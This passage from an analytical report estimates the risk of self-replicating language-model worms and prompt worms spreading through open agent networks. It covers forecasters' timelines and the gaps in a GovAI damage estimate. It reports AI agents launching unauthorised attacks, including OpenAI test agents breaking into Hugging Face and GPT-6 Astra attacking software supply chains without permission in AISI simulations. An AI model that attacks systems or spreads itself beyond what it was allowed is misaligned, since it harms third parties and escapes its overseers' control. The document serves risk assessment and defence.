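| Small models can complete the copying task in Anthropic's test | Zhou and Freeman | End of 2026, with working replicators possible soon after |
| First self-replicating language-model worm in the wild | A reader of *The Agentic Clusterfuck* | By July 2027 |
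| A flood of agents that pay for themselves | *The Agentic Clusterfuck* | About 35% within a few years |

The reader who named July 2027 posted on the forum LessWrong. Someone who appears to be the same person later gave a 20% chance of such a worm by the end of 2026 and 80% by the end of 2027, which works out to a 75% chance during 2027 if none appears by the end of 2026. The reader had misremembered the University of Toronto's worm as not copying its own model. After learning that it did, the reader thought the remaining obstacles would probably be easy to overcome.

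These are individual judgements, and nobody has reported how accurate the forecasters' earlier predictions were. The early dates are still reasonable, because a first case only requires one person to release a worm that spreads to some badly protected machines, and researchers have already built most of the parts. The first confirmed case could come well after the first actual one, because somebody would have to detect the worm and establish that a language model was directing it.

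The LessWrong reader expects the first confirmed worm to be a major hassle for its victims but mostly a curiosity to everyone else, with losses not much greater than those from conventional attacks. The reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* expects persona copies to multiply until they use up the available income or computing power. If so, the number of copies would depend on how much of those resources is available.

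### What the GovAI estimate leaves out

Halstead and Righetti limit their model to worms that people build and that cannot rewrite themselves after release. They exclude botnets, attacks that rely on deceiving people, and worms that do damage only through the traffic they create. The $1–10 billion figure therefore leaves out most of what could spread through an open agent network.

The shortage of elite exploits that limits destructive worms in the model would not limit a prompt worm. Its damage would depend on how many agents it reached and what each was allowed to do. If it reached all 206,839 agents that Moltbook listed as human-verified in June, losses would have to average about $4,800 per agent to total $1 billion. That seems unlikely while most agents with wallets hold almost nothing, but it would be much more plausible if companies gave similar agents access to their payments, customer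 records or software.

A worm like the University of Toronto's, which plans its own attacks, would not need an elite exploit either, but defenders would have more time than they had with NotPetya. The GovAI figures could therefore underestimate the chance of an outbreak and overestimate the damage a typical one would do.

The model also includes only human attackers' willingness to attack. It has no term for agents that start an attack nobody asked for, as OpenAI's test agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install, which is also how the Shai-Hulud worms spread. The simulations do not show how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, or whether they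 would copy themselves.

For these cases, the number of people who want to cause harm is a poor guide to the risk. Even a very rare failure could matter if enough agents are running. If one agent in a million began an unauthorised attack in a given year, a network of 100,000 agents would average one such attack per decade, and a network of 100 million would average 100 a year. Nobody has measured the true rate, which would vary with each agent's model, permissions and task. Agents running the same model might also fail together.
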